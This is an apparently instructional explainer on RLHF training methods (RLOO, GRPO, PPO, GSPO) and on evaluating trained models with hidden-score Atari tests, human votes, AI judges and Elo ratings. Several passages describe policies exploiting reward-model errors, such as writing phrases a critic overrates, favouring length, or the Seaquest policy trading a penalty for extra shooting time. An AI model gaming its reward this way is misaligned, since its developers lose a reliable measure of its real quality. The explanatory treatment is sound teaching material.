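The formula never uses the derivative of the reward, so the same update works for Go and for text. In a game, the probability of an episode also depends on how the emulator or the opponent responds. Lambert's *Lecture 3* shows that those responses don't depend on the policy's weights, so they drop out of the gradient. The KL penalty inside R does depend on the weights, but the extra term it adds to the gradient averages to zero, for the same reason that a baseline's term does.

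### Baselines, and an example with four completions

Suppose the policy is equally likely to write completions A, B, C and D, whose penalised rewards are 1.2, 0.8, 0.2 and −0.2. If the program samples only C, its positive reward makes the update raise C's probability, even though C's reward is below the average of 0.5. Over many samples, the larger updates towards A and B make C less probable, but many individual updates change the probabilities in the wrong direction.

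The remedy is to subtract a baseline b, the reward expected for the prompt, and use the advantage R − b in place of R. With a baseline of 0.5, C's advantage is −0.3 and its probability falls. Subtracting b doesn't change the average update, because its contribution is

Σ π(y|x) · b · ∇log π(y|x) = b · ∇Σ π(y|x) = b · ∇1 = 0

The baseline reduces the noise. In this example, a single sample pushes the raw score for A by 0.175 on average with or without the baseline, but the variance of that push is 0.183 without the baseline and 0.049 with it.

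REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is the simplest policy-gradient method of this kind. Its baseline can be a running average of all past rewards. That is a crude choice for RLHF because reward-model scores aren't comparable across prompts, so the average may be far too high for one prompt and too low for another.

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) draws several completions for each prompt and uses the average reward of the others as each completion's baseline. Completion A has a reward of 1.2 and a baseline of (0.8 + 0.2 − 0.2) / 3, or 0.27, so its advantage is 0.93. The gradient estimate stays unbiased because a completion's own reward doesn't enter its baseline.

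DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in a paper on mathematics and later used it for R1. GRPO subtracts the mean of the whole group from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Here the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.54, so A's advantage is 0.7 / 0.54, or 1.30.

| Completion | Penalised reward | Average of the other three | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage | Probability after one RLOO update |
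|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 1.30 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.60 | −0.40 | −0.56 | 0.24 |
| D | −0.2 | 0.73 | −0.93 | −1.30 | 0.22 |

Lambert's example code computes the standard deviation with n − 1 instead of n, which would give GRPO advantages of about 1.13 and 0.48. GRPO usually applies the KL penalty separately, but the table uses the same penalised rewards for both to make the methods easier to compare.

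The last column comes from a toy policy with four logits, one per completion. A logit is the raw score that the network converts into a probability. All four start equal, so each completion has a probability of 0.25. For a sampled completion, the derivative of log π is 1 − 0.25 with respect to its own logit and −0.25 with respect to each of the others. When these derivatives are weighted by the advantages and averaged over the four samples, the −0.25 terms cancel because the advantages add up to zero. The gradient for each logit is therefore a quarter of its completion's advantage: 0.233, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.233. With a step size of 0.5, the logits change by 0.117, 0.05, −0.05 and −0.117, and the probabilities become 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22. The average reward rises from 0.50 to 0.55.

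A real language model has logits for individual tokens rather than whole completions, so the update gives every token in A the same advantage, 0.93. If all four summaries start with "The", the advantages applied to that token are 0.93, 0.40, −0.40 and −0.93, which cancel. The update changes the probabilities of the tokens that distinguish the better summaries from the worse ones.

### PPO's limit on each update

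Generating text is slow, so developers often want several updates from each batch. After the first update, however, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the completions. PPO, or proximal policy optimization, corrects for this with a ratio for each token:

ratio = (token's probability under the current policy) / (its probability when the policy generated it)

If a token had a probability of 0.20 when the policy generated it and has a probability of 0.26 now, the ratio of new to old is 1.3. The old probability comes from the policy at the start of the current batch, not from the frozen reference model.

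For each token, PPO then maximises

min(ratio · A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where A is the advantage and clip replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With the common setting ε = 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2.

| Advantage | Ratio | Ratio · A | Clipped ratio · A | Minimum | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Raises the probability |
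| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | Lowers the probability |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |

In the first row, the minimum stays at 1.2 when the policy changes slightly, so the gradient is zero. The token is already 30% more probable, and this batch doesn't push it any higher. In the second row, the probability of a good token has fallen, so the gradient still pushes it up. Clipping removes the gradient that would push a ratio further past the limit, but the ratio can still move further because updates for other tokens change the same weights.

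A fixed limit on the ratio restricts rare tokens more than common ones. With a limit of 1.2, a token with probability 0.80 can rise to 0.96 in one batch, but a token with probability 0.010 can rise only to 0.012. DAPO, a later recipe based on GRPO, therefore sets the upper limit at 1.28.

If the program makes only one update per batch, every ratio is exactly 1, nothing gets clipped, and PPO becomes an ordinary policy gradient. Lambert says many language-model runs work this way. DAPO makes 16 updates per batch. Tülu 3 made four for its 8- and 70-billion-parameter models but only one for its 405-billion-parameter model, to keep training stable.

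### The value function

PPO takes its baseline from a value function, or critic, which is trained alongside the policy. The critic is usually a copy of the language model modified to output one number per token. It gives a baseline for every position in the text, so one completion per prompt is enough.

With no discount, the error in the critic's prediction at token t is

δₜ = rₜ + V(text after the token) − V(text before the token)

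and the advantage adds up this error and later ones:

Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

This formula is called generalized advantage estimation, and λ lies between 0 and 1. For example, completion A might have four tokens and receive its whole reward of 1.2 at the end. The critic predicts 0.5 before the first token, then 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0.

| Token | Critic's prediction before it | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
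|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With λ = 0, the second token gets the most credit because the prediction rose most when the policy wrote it. This is precise if the critic is right, but if the critic overrates any text containing a certain phrase, the policy learns to write that phrase even when the final reward doesn't rise. With λ = 1, each advantage is the actual reward minus the prediction, so the critic is only a baseline and its errors add noise but no bias. The drawback is that each token's advantage depends on everything the policy happened to write afterwards. A common setting for language models is λ = 0.95.

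### PPO, RLOO and GRPO compared

RLOO and GRPO don't use a value function, which is one of the four networks that PPO keeps in memory. This saves more than a quarter of the memory because a network in training also needs space for gradients and other records. With the widely used Adam optimiser, a network in training takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter, and a frozen one takes two. If all four networks have 7 billion parameters, PPO needs about 252 gigabytes for them, while RLOO and GRPO need about 140.

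| | PPO | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks in training | Policy and value function | Policy | Policy |
| Frozen networks | Reference and reward models | Reference and reward models | Reference and reward models |
| Completions per prompt | One is enough | At least two | Several, often 16 or more |
| Advantage | A different one for each token | The same for the whole completion | The same for the whole completion |
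| Known biases | Errors of the value function, if λ is below 1 | None in the basic form | Extra weight for groups with similar rewards, and unequal weight per token for short and long completions |

GRPO is close to both PPO and RLOO. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), it keeps PPO's ratio and clipping rule and changes only how advantages are computed. If GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation, its advantages in the example would be 0.7, 0.3, −0.3 and −0.7, which are three quarters of RLOO's.

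The division can amplify small differences. In the earlier example of a reward model that ranked four completions correctly but scored them 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, GRPO's advantages would be −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. These are as large as the advantages for A to D, whose rewards are almost fifty times as far apart. This helps if the small gaps reflect real differences in quality. If they are errors of the reward model, GRPO trains on them as strongly as it would on real differences.

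With right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. If one answer in 16 is correct, the standard deviation is 0.24 and the division multiplies the advantages by about four. If eight are correct, it only doubles them. A variant called Dr. GRPO removes this bias by leaving out the division. Lambert notes that this has a drawback, because the policy may have the most to learn from a hard question that it answered correctly only once.

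The length bias comes from averaging over each completion's tokens before averaging over completions. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 pushes each of its tokens down by 0.01 if it has 100 tokens, but by only 0.001 if it has 1,000. This smaller penalty per token in long wrong answers can encourage rambling. DAPO instead averages over all the tokens in the batch, and Dr. GRPO divides by a fixed maximum length, so a token has the same weight in short and long answers.

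### Which parts of PPO language models need

Wolfe points out that PPO comes from research in which networks learned Atari games and robot movement from scratch. Policy-gradient estimates in that setting were very noisy, and one bad update could ruin the policy, so a critic and clipping were worth the added complexity.

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, tested whether RLHF has the same problems by varying and removing parts of PPO. They varied λ while training a model based on Llama-7B on dialogues from Anthropic. The reward was highest with λ = 1 and fell with each reduction, so relying more on the critic made training worse. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing both clipping and the ratio left results unchanged or slightly better.

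The researchers then compared whole methods. GPT-4 judged each model's output against a human-written summary or against the preferred reply in the dialogue dataset. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 chose the trained model's text.

| Method | Reddit summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Policy gradient per token, with a learned baseline | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
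| REINFORCE with a running average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, 2 completions per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, 4 completions per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

REINFORCE, which treats the whole completion as one action, did at least as well as the method that treats each token as an action. Learning from bad completions also helped. RLOO with two completions per prompt averaged 61.3% over the three columns, compared with 59.5% for a method that drew four completions, fine-tuned the model on the best and discarded the rest.

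The evidence that PPO did worse is more convincing than the evidence of how much worse it did. On the Llama dialogues, PPO's replies averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four completions. Such short replies suggest that something went wrong in the PPO runs, and better settings might have fixed it. In addition, the judge was a language model, and Ahmadian and colleagues didn't check its choices against people's.

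Later work has strengthened the case for a critic. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) trace much of the trouble to the usual way of training critics, which is often unstable. They limit the critic's predictions to the possible range of rewards, train it on the rewards that completions received rather than on its own later predictions, and adapt λ to the length of the text. Because the critic is only needed during training, it can also take the correct answer or the grading rubric as input, which the policy can't. On mathematical tasks, with models from 1.5 to 30 billion parameters, this method matched or beat a group-based one with only one response per prompt.

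*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) reports more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, on control tasks, short mathematics problems and long command-line tasks. PPO generally outperformed GRPO when batches were small. With larger batches, GRPO often outperformed versions of PPO that relied heavily on the critic and matched versions that relied on it only lightly. GRPO needed larger batches to catch up on longer, more complex tasks. This makes sense because averaging over many samples reduces noise but not the critic's bias.

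A developer who trains on short answers and can run large batches therefore has little need for a critic. A critic is easier to justify when each episode takes a lot of computing, for example when an agent spends an hour on a task and 16 attempts would take 16 hours of computing.

### Why the starting policy matters so much

Earlier researchers had found REINFORCE too noisy for language. Ahmadian and colleagues reply that those experiments began with random or weakly trained models. After pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, a model gives most of the probability at each step to a few of the tens of thousands of available tokens.

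The effect on noise can be calculated for one token. The update changes the logits by the advantage times a vector whose average squared length is 1 − Σp², where the sum runs over the probabilities of all the tokens. If the model chooses uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, this value is almost exactly 1. If it gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the value is 0.18. Most tokens in a fluent sentence are at least this predictable, so they add little noise, and the update mainly concerns the few places where the model was uncertain which token to choose.

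The starting policy also makes the rewards informative. Four samples from a fine-tuned model are readable summaries of varying quality, so their average reward is a sensible baseline.

*Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that group averages generally can't replace a critic in ordinary reinforcement learning tasks. The paper argues that the gains on language models can't come only from GRPO's baseline, because PPO and REINFORCE also do unexpectedly well on them. This fits the idea that a good starting policy would help all three methods, although the paper offers its own explanation.

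### Generating and training at the same time

Asynchronous training runs generation and updates in parallel on separate machines. Machines called actors generate completions and put them in a queue. Machines called learners take scored completions from the queue, update the weights and send new copies to the actors from time to time. If each stage takes a minute, a batch finishes every minute instead of every two, but its completions were generated with weights at least one update old.

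Stale samples bias the gradient because the older policy generated some texts more often, and others less often, than the current one would. Importance sampling corrects this by weighting each sample by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. A completion with probability 0.02 under the old policy and 0.03 under the current one gets a weight of 1.5. These weights become unmanageable for long texts. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more probable, the weight is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, and this one completion outweighs the rest of the batch.

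Programs therefore usually compute a weight for each token and cap it. Truncated importance sampling replaces any weight above a limit with the limit itself, which the open-source program Open Instruct sets at 2. The cap introduces some bias but stops a few tokens from dominating the update. Developers also use truncated importance sampling to correct for differences between the software that generates the text and the software that trains the model.

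Staleness also undermines the proof that a baseline is harmless, because ∇log π averages to zero only over samples from the current policy. For example, if the actors' copy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the learners' copy gives each 0.5, then even when the choice of token makes no difference to the reward, the average push on the two logits over the actors' samples is 0.1 and −0.1 times the average advantage. If the text so far is promising, most advantages at this point are positive, so the update pulls the learners' copy back toward the outdated one. Lambert describes a 2026 correction called score centering, which subtracts this average push, and says many leading laboratories have quietly reported using it.

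### One ratio for the whole completion

PPO and GRPO clip each token's probability ratio separately. In a good answer, a rare but decisive token may reach the clipping limit first, and it then gets no further gradient from that batch. These ratios are especially erratic in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their sub-networks for each token, because a small change in the weights can send a token through different sub-networks.

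The Qwen team at Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, proposed a different unit in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), or GSPO. It computes one ratio per completion, the geometric mean of the token ratios:

s = (ratio₁ · ratio₂ · … · ratio_T)^(1/T)

where T is the number of tokens. Suppose one token in a 2,000-token answer has a ratio of 1.5 and all the others have a ratio of 1. If the answer's advantage is positive, PPO drops that token's gradient. GSPO gives every token the weight 1.5^(1/2000), or 1.0002. Because such averages stay close to 1, the default limits are very tight, at 0.9997 and 1.0004. For a 2,000-token answer the upper limit still lets the probability of the whole text grow by a factor of about 2.2. Once an answer passes the limit, GSPO drops all of its tokens together.

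The Qwen team reports that GSPO trains more efficiently than GRPO and stabilises mixture-of-experts models without special measures. One argument for GSPO is that its ratio applies to the whole completion, as the reward does. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) argues that a single ratio obscures the role of individual tokens and that GSPO's tight limits on it can slow learning. *HISPO* (2026) similarly criticises GSPO for treating long reasoning as a single unit, and divides it into segments instead.

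GSPO's benefit may come from its clipping rather than its ratio. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports an experiment on mathematics with a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. One version weighted the completions by GSPO's ratio, and another dropped the weights but kept the clipping. Their learning curves mostly overlapped. This is consistent with the finding that RLHF could do without clipping, because the policy in those runs changed slowly and rarely reached the clipping limits.

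CISPO, another alternative, caps each token's weight but never removes its gradient, so the token with a ratio of 1.3 would still get an update, with a weight of at most the cap. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found CISPO marginally better than GSPO late in training. For most developers, the quality of their prompts and rewards matters more than a difference that small.

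### The whole loop

The pseudocode below uses RLOO's advantages and PPO's clipping. Here `logp` stands for the logarithm of a token's probability.

```
policy    = fine-tuned language model
reference = frozen copy of policy
K = 4            # completions per prompt
beta = 0.05      # strength of the KL penalty
eps = 0.2        # clipping range
updates = 1      # updates per batch

repeat until the reward stops improving or the budget runs out:

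    # 1. Generate and score
    for each prompt x in a new batch:
        for k = 1 to K:
            y[k] = sample a completion of x from policy
            old_logp[k] = logp of each token of y[k] under policy
            ref_logp[k] = logp of each token of y[k] under reference
            score = reward_model(x, y[k])
            if y[k] is unfinished: score = fixed low value
            R[k] = score - beta * sum(old_logp[k] - ref_logp[k])

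        # 2. Compare the completions of this prompt
        for k = 1 to K:
            baseline = (sum(R) - R[k]) / (K - 1)
            A[k] = R[k] - baseline

    # 3. Update the policy
    repeat updates times:
        total = 0
        for each completion k of each prompt, and each token t in it:
            ratio = exp(new_logp[k][t] - old_logp[k][t])
            total += min(ratio * A[k],
                         clip(ratio, 1 - eps, 1 + eps) * A[k])
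        loss = -total / (number of completions in the batch)
        change the weights of policy to reduce loss

    # 4. Log the measurements, and save some completions to read
```

With one update per batch, this is plain RLOO. For GRPO, the program would divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, average the loss over each completion's tokens and move the KL penalty from R to the loss. For GSPO, it would also replace the token ratios with their geometric mean. PPO would need a value function, a loss to train it and a separate advantage for each token.

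The following measurements are worth logging at every step.

| Quantity | What may be wrong |
|---|---|
| Average reward-model score, before the penalty | If it stays flat, the policy isn't learning |
| KL from the reference model | A sudden jump means that the policy is changing too fast |
| Share of prompts whose completions all get the same reward | If it is high, most of the batch has no effect |
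| Clip fraction, the share of tokens outside the clipping range | If it rises, the updates are too large or the samples too old |
| Difference between the actors' and learners' probabilities | If it grows, the actors' weights are stale or the two programs compute differently |
| Average length and share of unfinished completions | A steady drift may come from a length bias |
| Value function's error (PPO only) | If it stays high, the advantages are unreliable |

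The share of prompts whose sampled answers all receive the same reward is especially important for RLOO and GRPO, because these prompts take time to answer but give only zero advantages. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* recommends excluding them from later training. With right-or-wrong rewards, if the policy answers a question correctly 95% of the time, a group of 16 answers will be all correct 44% of the time (0.95¹⁶). As the policy improves, most prompts in a set that was useful at the start can therefore end up giving zero advantages.

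## Testing whether the trained model is better

The reward model's average score normally rises during training, because each update is meant to raise it. A developer can't conclude from this that the outputs are better, since the policy may have learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. To check, the developer can choose a task that has a true score, hide that score from the learner and look at it afterwards. Most writing tasks have no such score, so people compare the outputs instead.

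### Atari games with the score hidden

Christiano and colleagues used the seven games from the 2013 DQN paper. For each game, they trained one policy on the real reward and another on a reward model fitted to 5,500 choices that contractors made between clips of play. They also trained policies using simulated labels from a program that always chose the clip that had earned more points. If simulated labels give worse results than the real reward, the cause is learning the reward from comparisons. If contractors' labels give worse results than simulated ones, the cause is human error or a different idea of good play.

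Atari games display the score on screen, where a network could learn to read it, so the researchers blacked out that area, along with the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro. They also gave the learner no signal when it lost a life or when a game ended, since that would have revealed that something bad had happened. The contractors played the game for five minutes before they started comparing clips. They chose the clip in which "better things happen", judging only what they could see in it.

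Policies trained with simulated labels matched or nearly matched those trained on the real reward in BeamRider and Pong, even with only 3,300 labels. In Seaquest and Q\*bert, they learned more slowly but eventually came near the same level. In Breakout and Space Invaders, they improved a good deal but never caught up. The Space Invaders policy often cleared the first level, and the Breakout policy reached a score of 20, or 50 with enough labels.

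In most games, the contractors' labels worked about as well as the same number of simulated ones, or slightly worse. Often, 5,500 human labels worked about as well as roughly 3,300 error-free simulated ones, which is 40% fewer. Christiano and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the difference, including mistakes, disagreement between contractors who labelled the same run, and an uneven pace of work that concentrated the labels on a few stages of the game.

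Two games did not fit this pattern. In one of them, Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of blocks and changes their colours. The policy trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of this game are confusing to watch. Training did work when a program judged such clips by counting the points in them, so people probably had trouble judging the clips.

In Enduro, a racing game, training on human labels worked better than training on the real reward. The player earns points by overtaking other cars, but a policy that starts by driving randomly rarely manages this, so it has few successes to learn from. Simulated labels didn't help because they are based on the same points. The contractors tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, and the reward model learned to reward that progress too. Giving credit for steps towards a goal is called reward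 shaping.

On a set of simulated robot tasks, a reward model trained on 1,400 labels generated from the true reward, with no human input, led to slightly better results than the true reward itself. The researchers tentatively suggest this is because the reward model rewards behaviour that usually comes before a reward, so the policy gets useful feedback sooner.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reports a single run for each experiment with human labels and an average of three runs for its other Atari results, so small differences between the two mean little.

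### How far a learned reward falls short

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) repeated the test on nine games. They left out Space Invaders and added Hero, Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, in which random play rarely scores any points. An expert game tester recorded a few attempts at each game. The policy, a descendant of DQN, first learned to imitate these recordings and then trained on a reward model. The reward model learned from 6,800 simulated labels and from automatic comparisons that ranked the tester's clips above clips of the early policy.

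The table compares the resulting scores with those of the same learning method trained on the true reward.

| Game | Learned reward | True reward | Tester's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 4,100 | 5,170 | 16,204 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 | 38 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 | 641 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 | 71,023 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 | 33,220 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 | −8 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 | 72,415 |
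| Q\*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 | 89,210 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 | 74,374 |

Policies trained on the learned reward scored higher than policies trained on the game score in Pong and Private Eye, and lower in the other seven games. They reached a third of the score in Hero and only 4% in Seaquest. Part of the Seaquest result comes from how the experimenters hid the score. They kept the policy from seeing games end and gave it a small penalty instead. The player's submarine has to surface for air, but the policy gained more from the extra time shooting than it lost from the penalty. Comparisons also convey little about the size of a reward. If one clip earns 10 points, the label is the same whether the other earns 11 or 100. This matters in Seaquest because the game gives far more points for bringing divers to the surface than for hitting a target.

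Ibarz and colleagues caution that the comparison is unequal. The policy trained on the true reward received it at each of 50 million steps, while the labels covered 6,800 pairs of 25-step clips, or at most 340,000 steps (0.7% of the total). A fair comparison would be with a policy that received the true reward on about 1% of its steps. The researchers expect that such a policy would play very poorly, but they don't report figures. With so little feedback, a third of the full score in Hero is a respectable result.

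The table also doesn't cover human judges, since a program produced the labels. When contractors did the labelling, the scores were similar in most games, better in BeamRider and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors made mistakes in 5% to 10% of comparisons, which mattered little except in Montezuma's Revenge. They also marked down clips there in which the character died, although the game doesn't deduct points for dying, and the policy became passive. Such a policy fails a test with a hidden score, even if it did what the contractors had asked for.

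The learning algorithm can matter as much as the reward. With simulated labels and no recordings to imitate, the policy-gradient learner of Christiano and colleagues scored 0 in Enduro, while their DQN-based learner scored about 1,600. In Q\*bert, the policy-gradient learner scored 13,000 and the DQN-based one 5,800. The advantage of human labels in Enduro was therefore measured against a learner that was bad at finding its first points.

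### The same test on text

Ziegler and colleagues ran a comparable test on a language model, using a sentiment classifier in place of human judges. They trained the classifier on Amazon reviews to estimate the odds that a text is positive, and treated the logarithm of those odds as the true reward for continuing a story. The simulated labeller saw four continuations at a time and always picked the one with the highest score. With 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices, the policy scored nearly as high as one trained directly on the classifier's output.

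As on the robot tasks, learning was sometimes faster in the early stages with the learned reward than with direct access to the true reward. But the simulated labeller's choices were always consistent, whereas the researchers agreed on the best of four real continuations only about 60% of the time. The experiment shows that comparisons can contain enough information to train a language model, but it doesn't show that people's comparisons do.

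Ziegler and colleagues also tested the classifier itself. They trained one policy on its scores and another on 5,000 human choices of the happiest continuation, then asked people which policy's continuations they preferred. People chose the second policy's text in 77% of cases. The classifier, which had learned from product reviews, was a poor guide to what readers find cheerful in a story, although it had worked well as a hidden true reward.

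### When only votes can decide

In a preference test, two models respond to the same prompts, and people who don't know which model wrote which response pick the better one. A model's win rate is the share of prompts on which it wins. Ziegler and colleagues used 1,024 story excerpts; three labellers judged each, and the majority decided. The policies trained on 5,000 human choices beat the untuned model in 88% of cases when the goal was positive sentiment and in 86% when it was vivid description.

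With 1,024 excerpts, the random choice of excerpts moves a win rate near 50% by up to about three percentage points either way, so these results are far outside the margin of error. But this margin ignores random differences between training runs. On Reddit summaries, a policy trained with 60,000 labels beat one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time. The sample of posts can't account for a ten-point shortfall, yet it is hard to believe that extra labels do harm. The researchers suspect noise, and left out error bars for their style results because they had no estimate of the variation between runs, which they considered the largest source of error. If a developer trains one model with each of two methods, a close vote between the models gives very little evidence about which method is better.

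The choice of judges matters even more. The same labellers preferred the 60,000-label policy's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But they also preferred the first three sentences of the text, copied unchanged, to the human summaries for 97% of posts and 89% of articles, so the policy's results are not strong evidence that it summarises better than people do. Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to test a model with the people who supplied its training labels. A good result shows that the policy has learned to produce what those people prefer, even where their preferences come from bad habits as judges. Comparing the model with a trivial alternative, such as the copied sentences, is an easy way to discover such habits.

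### A stricter test for summaries

Stiennon and colleagues designed their tests with this experience in mind. Their labellers read each summary and wrote down what they took it to mean before seeing the post, which brought out ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story would miss. Most batches also included pairs made up of a human-written summary and one from the supervised model, so that the researchers could detect a drifting standard if the labellers' preference between these two fixed sources changed. That preference stayed about the same over the months.

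As reported earlier, the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model had a win rate of 61% against the human references, and a supervised model ten times its size had 43%. These win rates don't come from a direct comparison of the two models, but the Bradley-Terry formula can be used to estimate how often the smaller model would beat the larger one. The odds of beating the references are 1.56 for the smaller model and 0.75 for the larger one. Their ratio, 2.07, corresponds to a 67% win rate for the smaller model.

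The RLHF models had learned to write longer summaries, which makes the result harder to interpret. Adjusting for length lowers their win rates by about five points and leaves the 6.7-billion-parameter model at about 65%. Length also accounts for about a third of its lead over a supervised model of the same size. It is debatable whether to discount the advantage that comes from length. A longer summary can contain more of the post, and the task allowed up to 48 tokens, but a summary preferred for its length isn't necessarily better written.

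Labellers also rated summaries on a scale from 1 to 7, which gives more detail than votes. They gave the larger RLHF model's summaries the top overall score 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the human references and 20% for the supervised model. The model improved on accuracy and coherence, but most on coverage, meaning how much of the important information a summary includes. It also did well on news articles, which it had never trained on. Its news summaries came close in quality to those of a model of the same size fine-tuned on news summaries, despite being about half as long.

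Stiennon and colleagues showed that RLHF beats imitating the reference summaries, but not how it compares with imitating good ones. Reddit users had added the references to their own posts, and presumably wrote many of them in a hurry. The labellers spent thousands of hours on comparisons and could have spent that time writing careful summaries for a supervised model to imitate, but the researchers couldn't afford to try both.

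### InstructGPT and fresh raters

Ouyang and colleagues applied the same kind of test to general requests. About 40 contractors compared answers to prompts from customers whose requests had not been used in training. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

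GPT-3 was at a disadvantage here because it continues documents, and the prompt contained no instruction to act as an assistant. The researchers therefore also tested it with an introduction designed to get it to follow instructions. Two of them spent an hour each looking for the best wording, and they used the version that the reward model scored highest. InstructGPT's win rate fell to 71% against GPT-3 with this introduction, so a good part of its original lead came from behaviour that could also be produced by prompting.

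To test whether the model had only learned its own labellers' preferences, Ouyang and colleagues hired more people, who had produced none of the training data and hadn't taken the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the original labellers. The researchers also divided the original labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of those four groups 72.4% of the time and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time. The small drop suggests that most of what the reward models learned was common to all the labellers. However, the new people came through the same agencies, so they were not a sample of the public. They also hadn't written the prompts, so they could only guess what each customer had wanted.

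Votes combine many qualities into one choice, so the researchers also had labellers check for specific faults. On tasks where the answer should use only the information provided, InstructGPT invented facts in 21% of its answers and GPT-3 in 41%. But RLHF made the model worse on several public benchmarks of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing some ordinary next-token training into the updates recovered most of the lost performance without changing how labellers voted, so the votes alone would not have revealed the problem.

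Benchmarks can also mislead because their tasks differ from what customers ask for. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and on T0, two large collections of public language tasks. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Public tasks are largely question answering and classification, which made up only about 18% of customers' requests.

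### AI judges

Developers now often use a language model in place of human voters, so a test that would take people several days can finish in minutes. Ahmadian and colleagues' comparison of PPO with simpler methods, described earlier, relied entirely on GPT-4's choices.

A judge's random errors make the difference between two models look smaller. Suppose people would prefer model A on 70% of prompts, and the judge disagrees with them on 20% of prompts, regardless of which model they prefer. Model A's measured win rate is then 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30%, or 62%. Model A still wins, and a developer who knows the error rate can calculate the true 70%.

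Systematic errors are more harmful because they can reverse the result. Language models used as judges may favour whichever answer comes first, the longer answer, or text that resembles their own. The order effect is easy to remove. If a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time, a model whose answers always come first appears to win 60% to 40%, but showing each pair in both orders brings the average back to 50%. Length bias is harder to remove because a longer answer is sometimes better. The effect can be large. When an edit improved a summary and made it shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but Stiennon and colleagues' reward model, itself a kind of automatic judge, scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

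A judge's reliability also depends heavily on the task. In the 2025 benchmarks described earlier, AI judges did much better on mathematics than on precise instructions, and one otherwise strong reward model did much worse on subtle errors and misleading style. Well-trained policies tend to differ in these subtle ways, so a judge's average score on easy pairs overstates how far a developer can trust it. Newer judges may be better, but a developer can check any judge by having people label a few hundred pairs from the actual test and measuring how often the judge agrees with them. People often agree with each other about 73% of the time, so the judge's agreement rate should be compared with that figure rather than with 100%.

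The warning about reusing raters also applies to AI judges. If the same language model supplies the training labels and judges the final test, the policy may have adapted to that model's preferences during training. A different model is a safer judge, though models trained on similar text may share many preferences.

### Elo ratings from games and from votes

Public voting sites, of which Chatbot Arena is the best known, replace hired raters with volunteers. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, votes for one and then learns their names. The site combines the votes into a rating for each model, usually on the Elo scale from chess, where a lead of d points predicts a win rate of

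1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

This allows a comparison between games and votes. The table gives the win rates reported above, and in the earlier account of AlphaZero, as Elo leads.

| Comparison | Win rate | Lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero against AlphaGo Zero, games of Go | 60% | 70 |
| Smaller RLHF model against human summaries, votes | 61% | 78 |
| InstructGPT against GPT-3 with an introduction, votes | 71% | 156 |
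| InstructGPT against plain GPT-3, votes | 85% | 301 |

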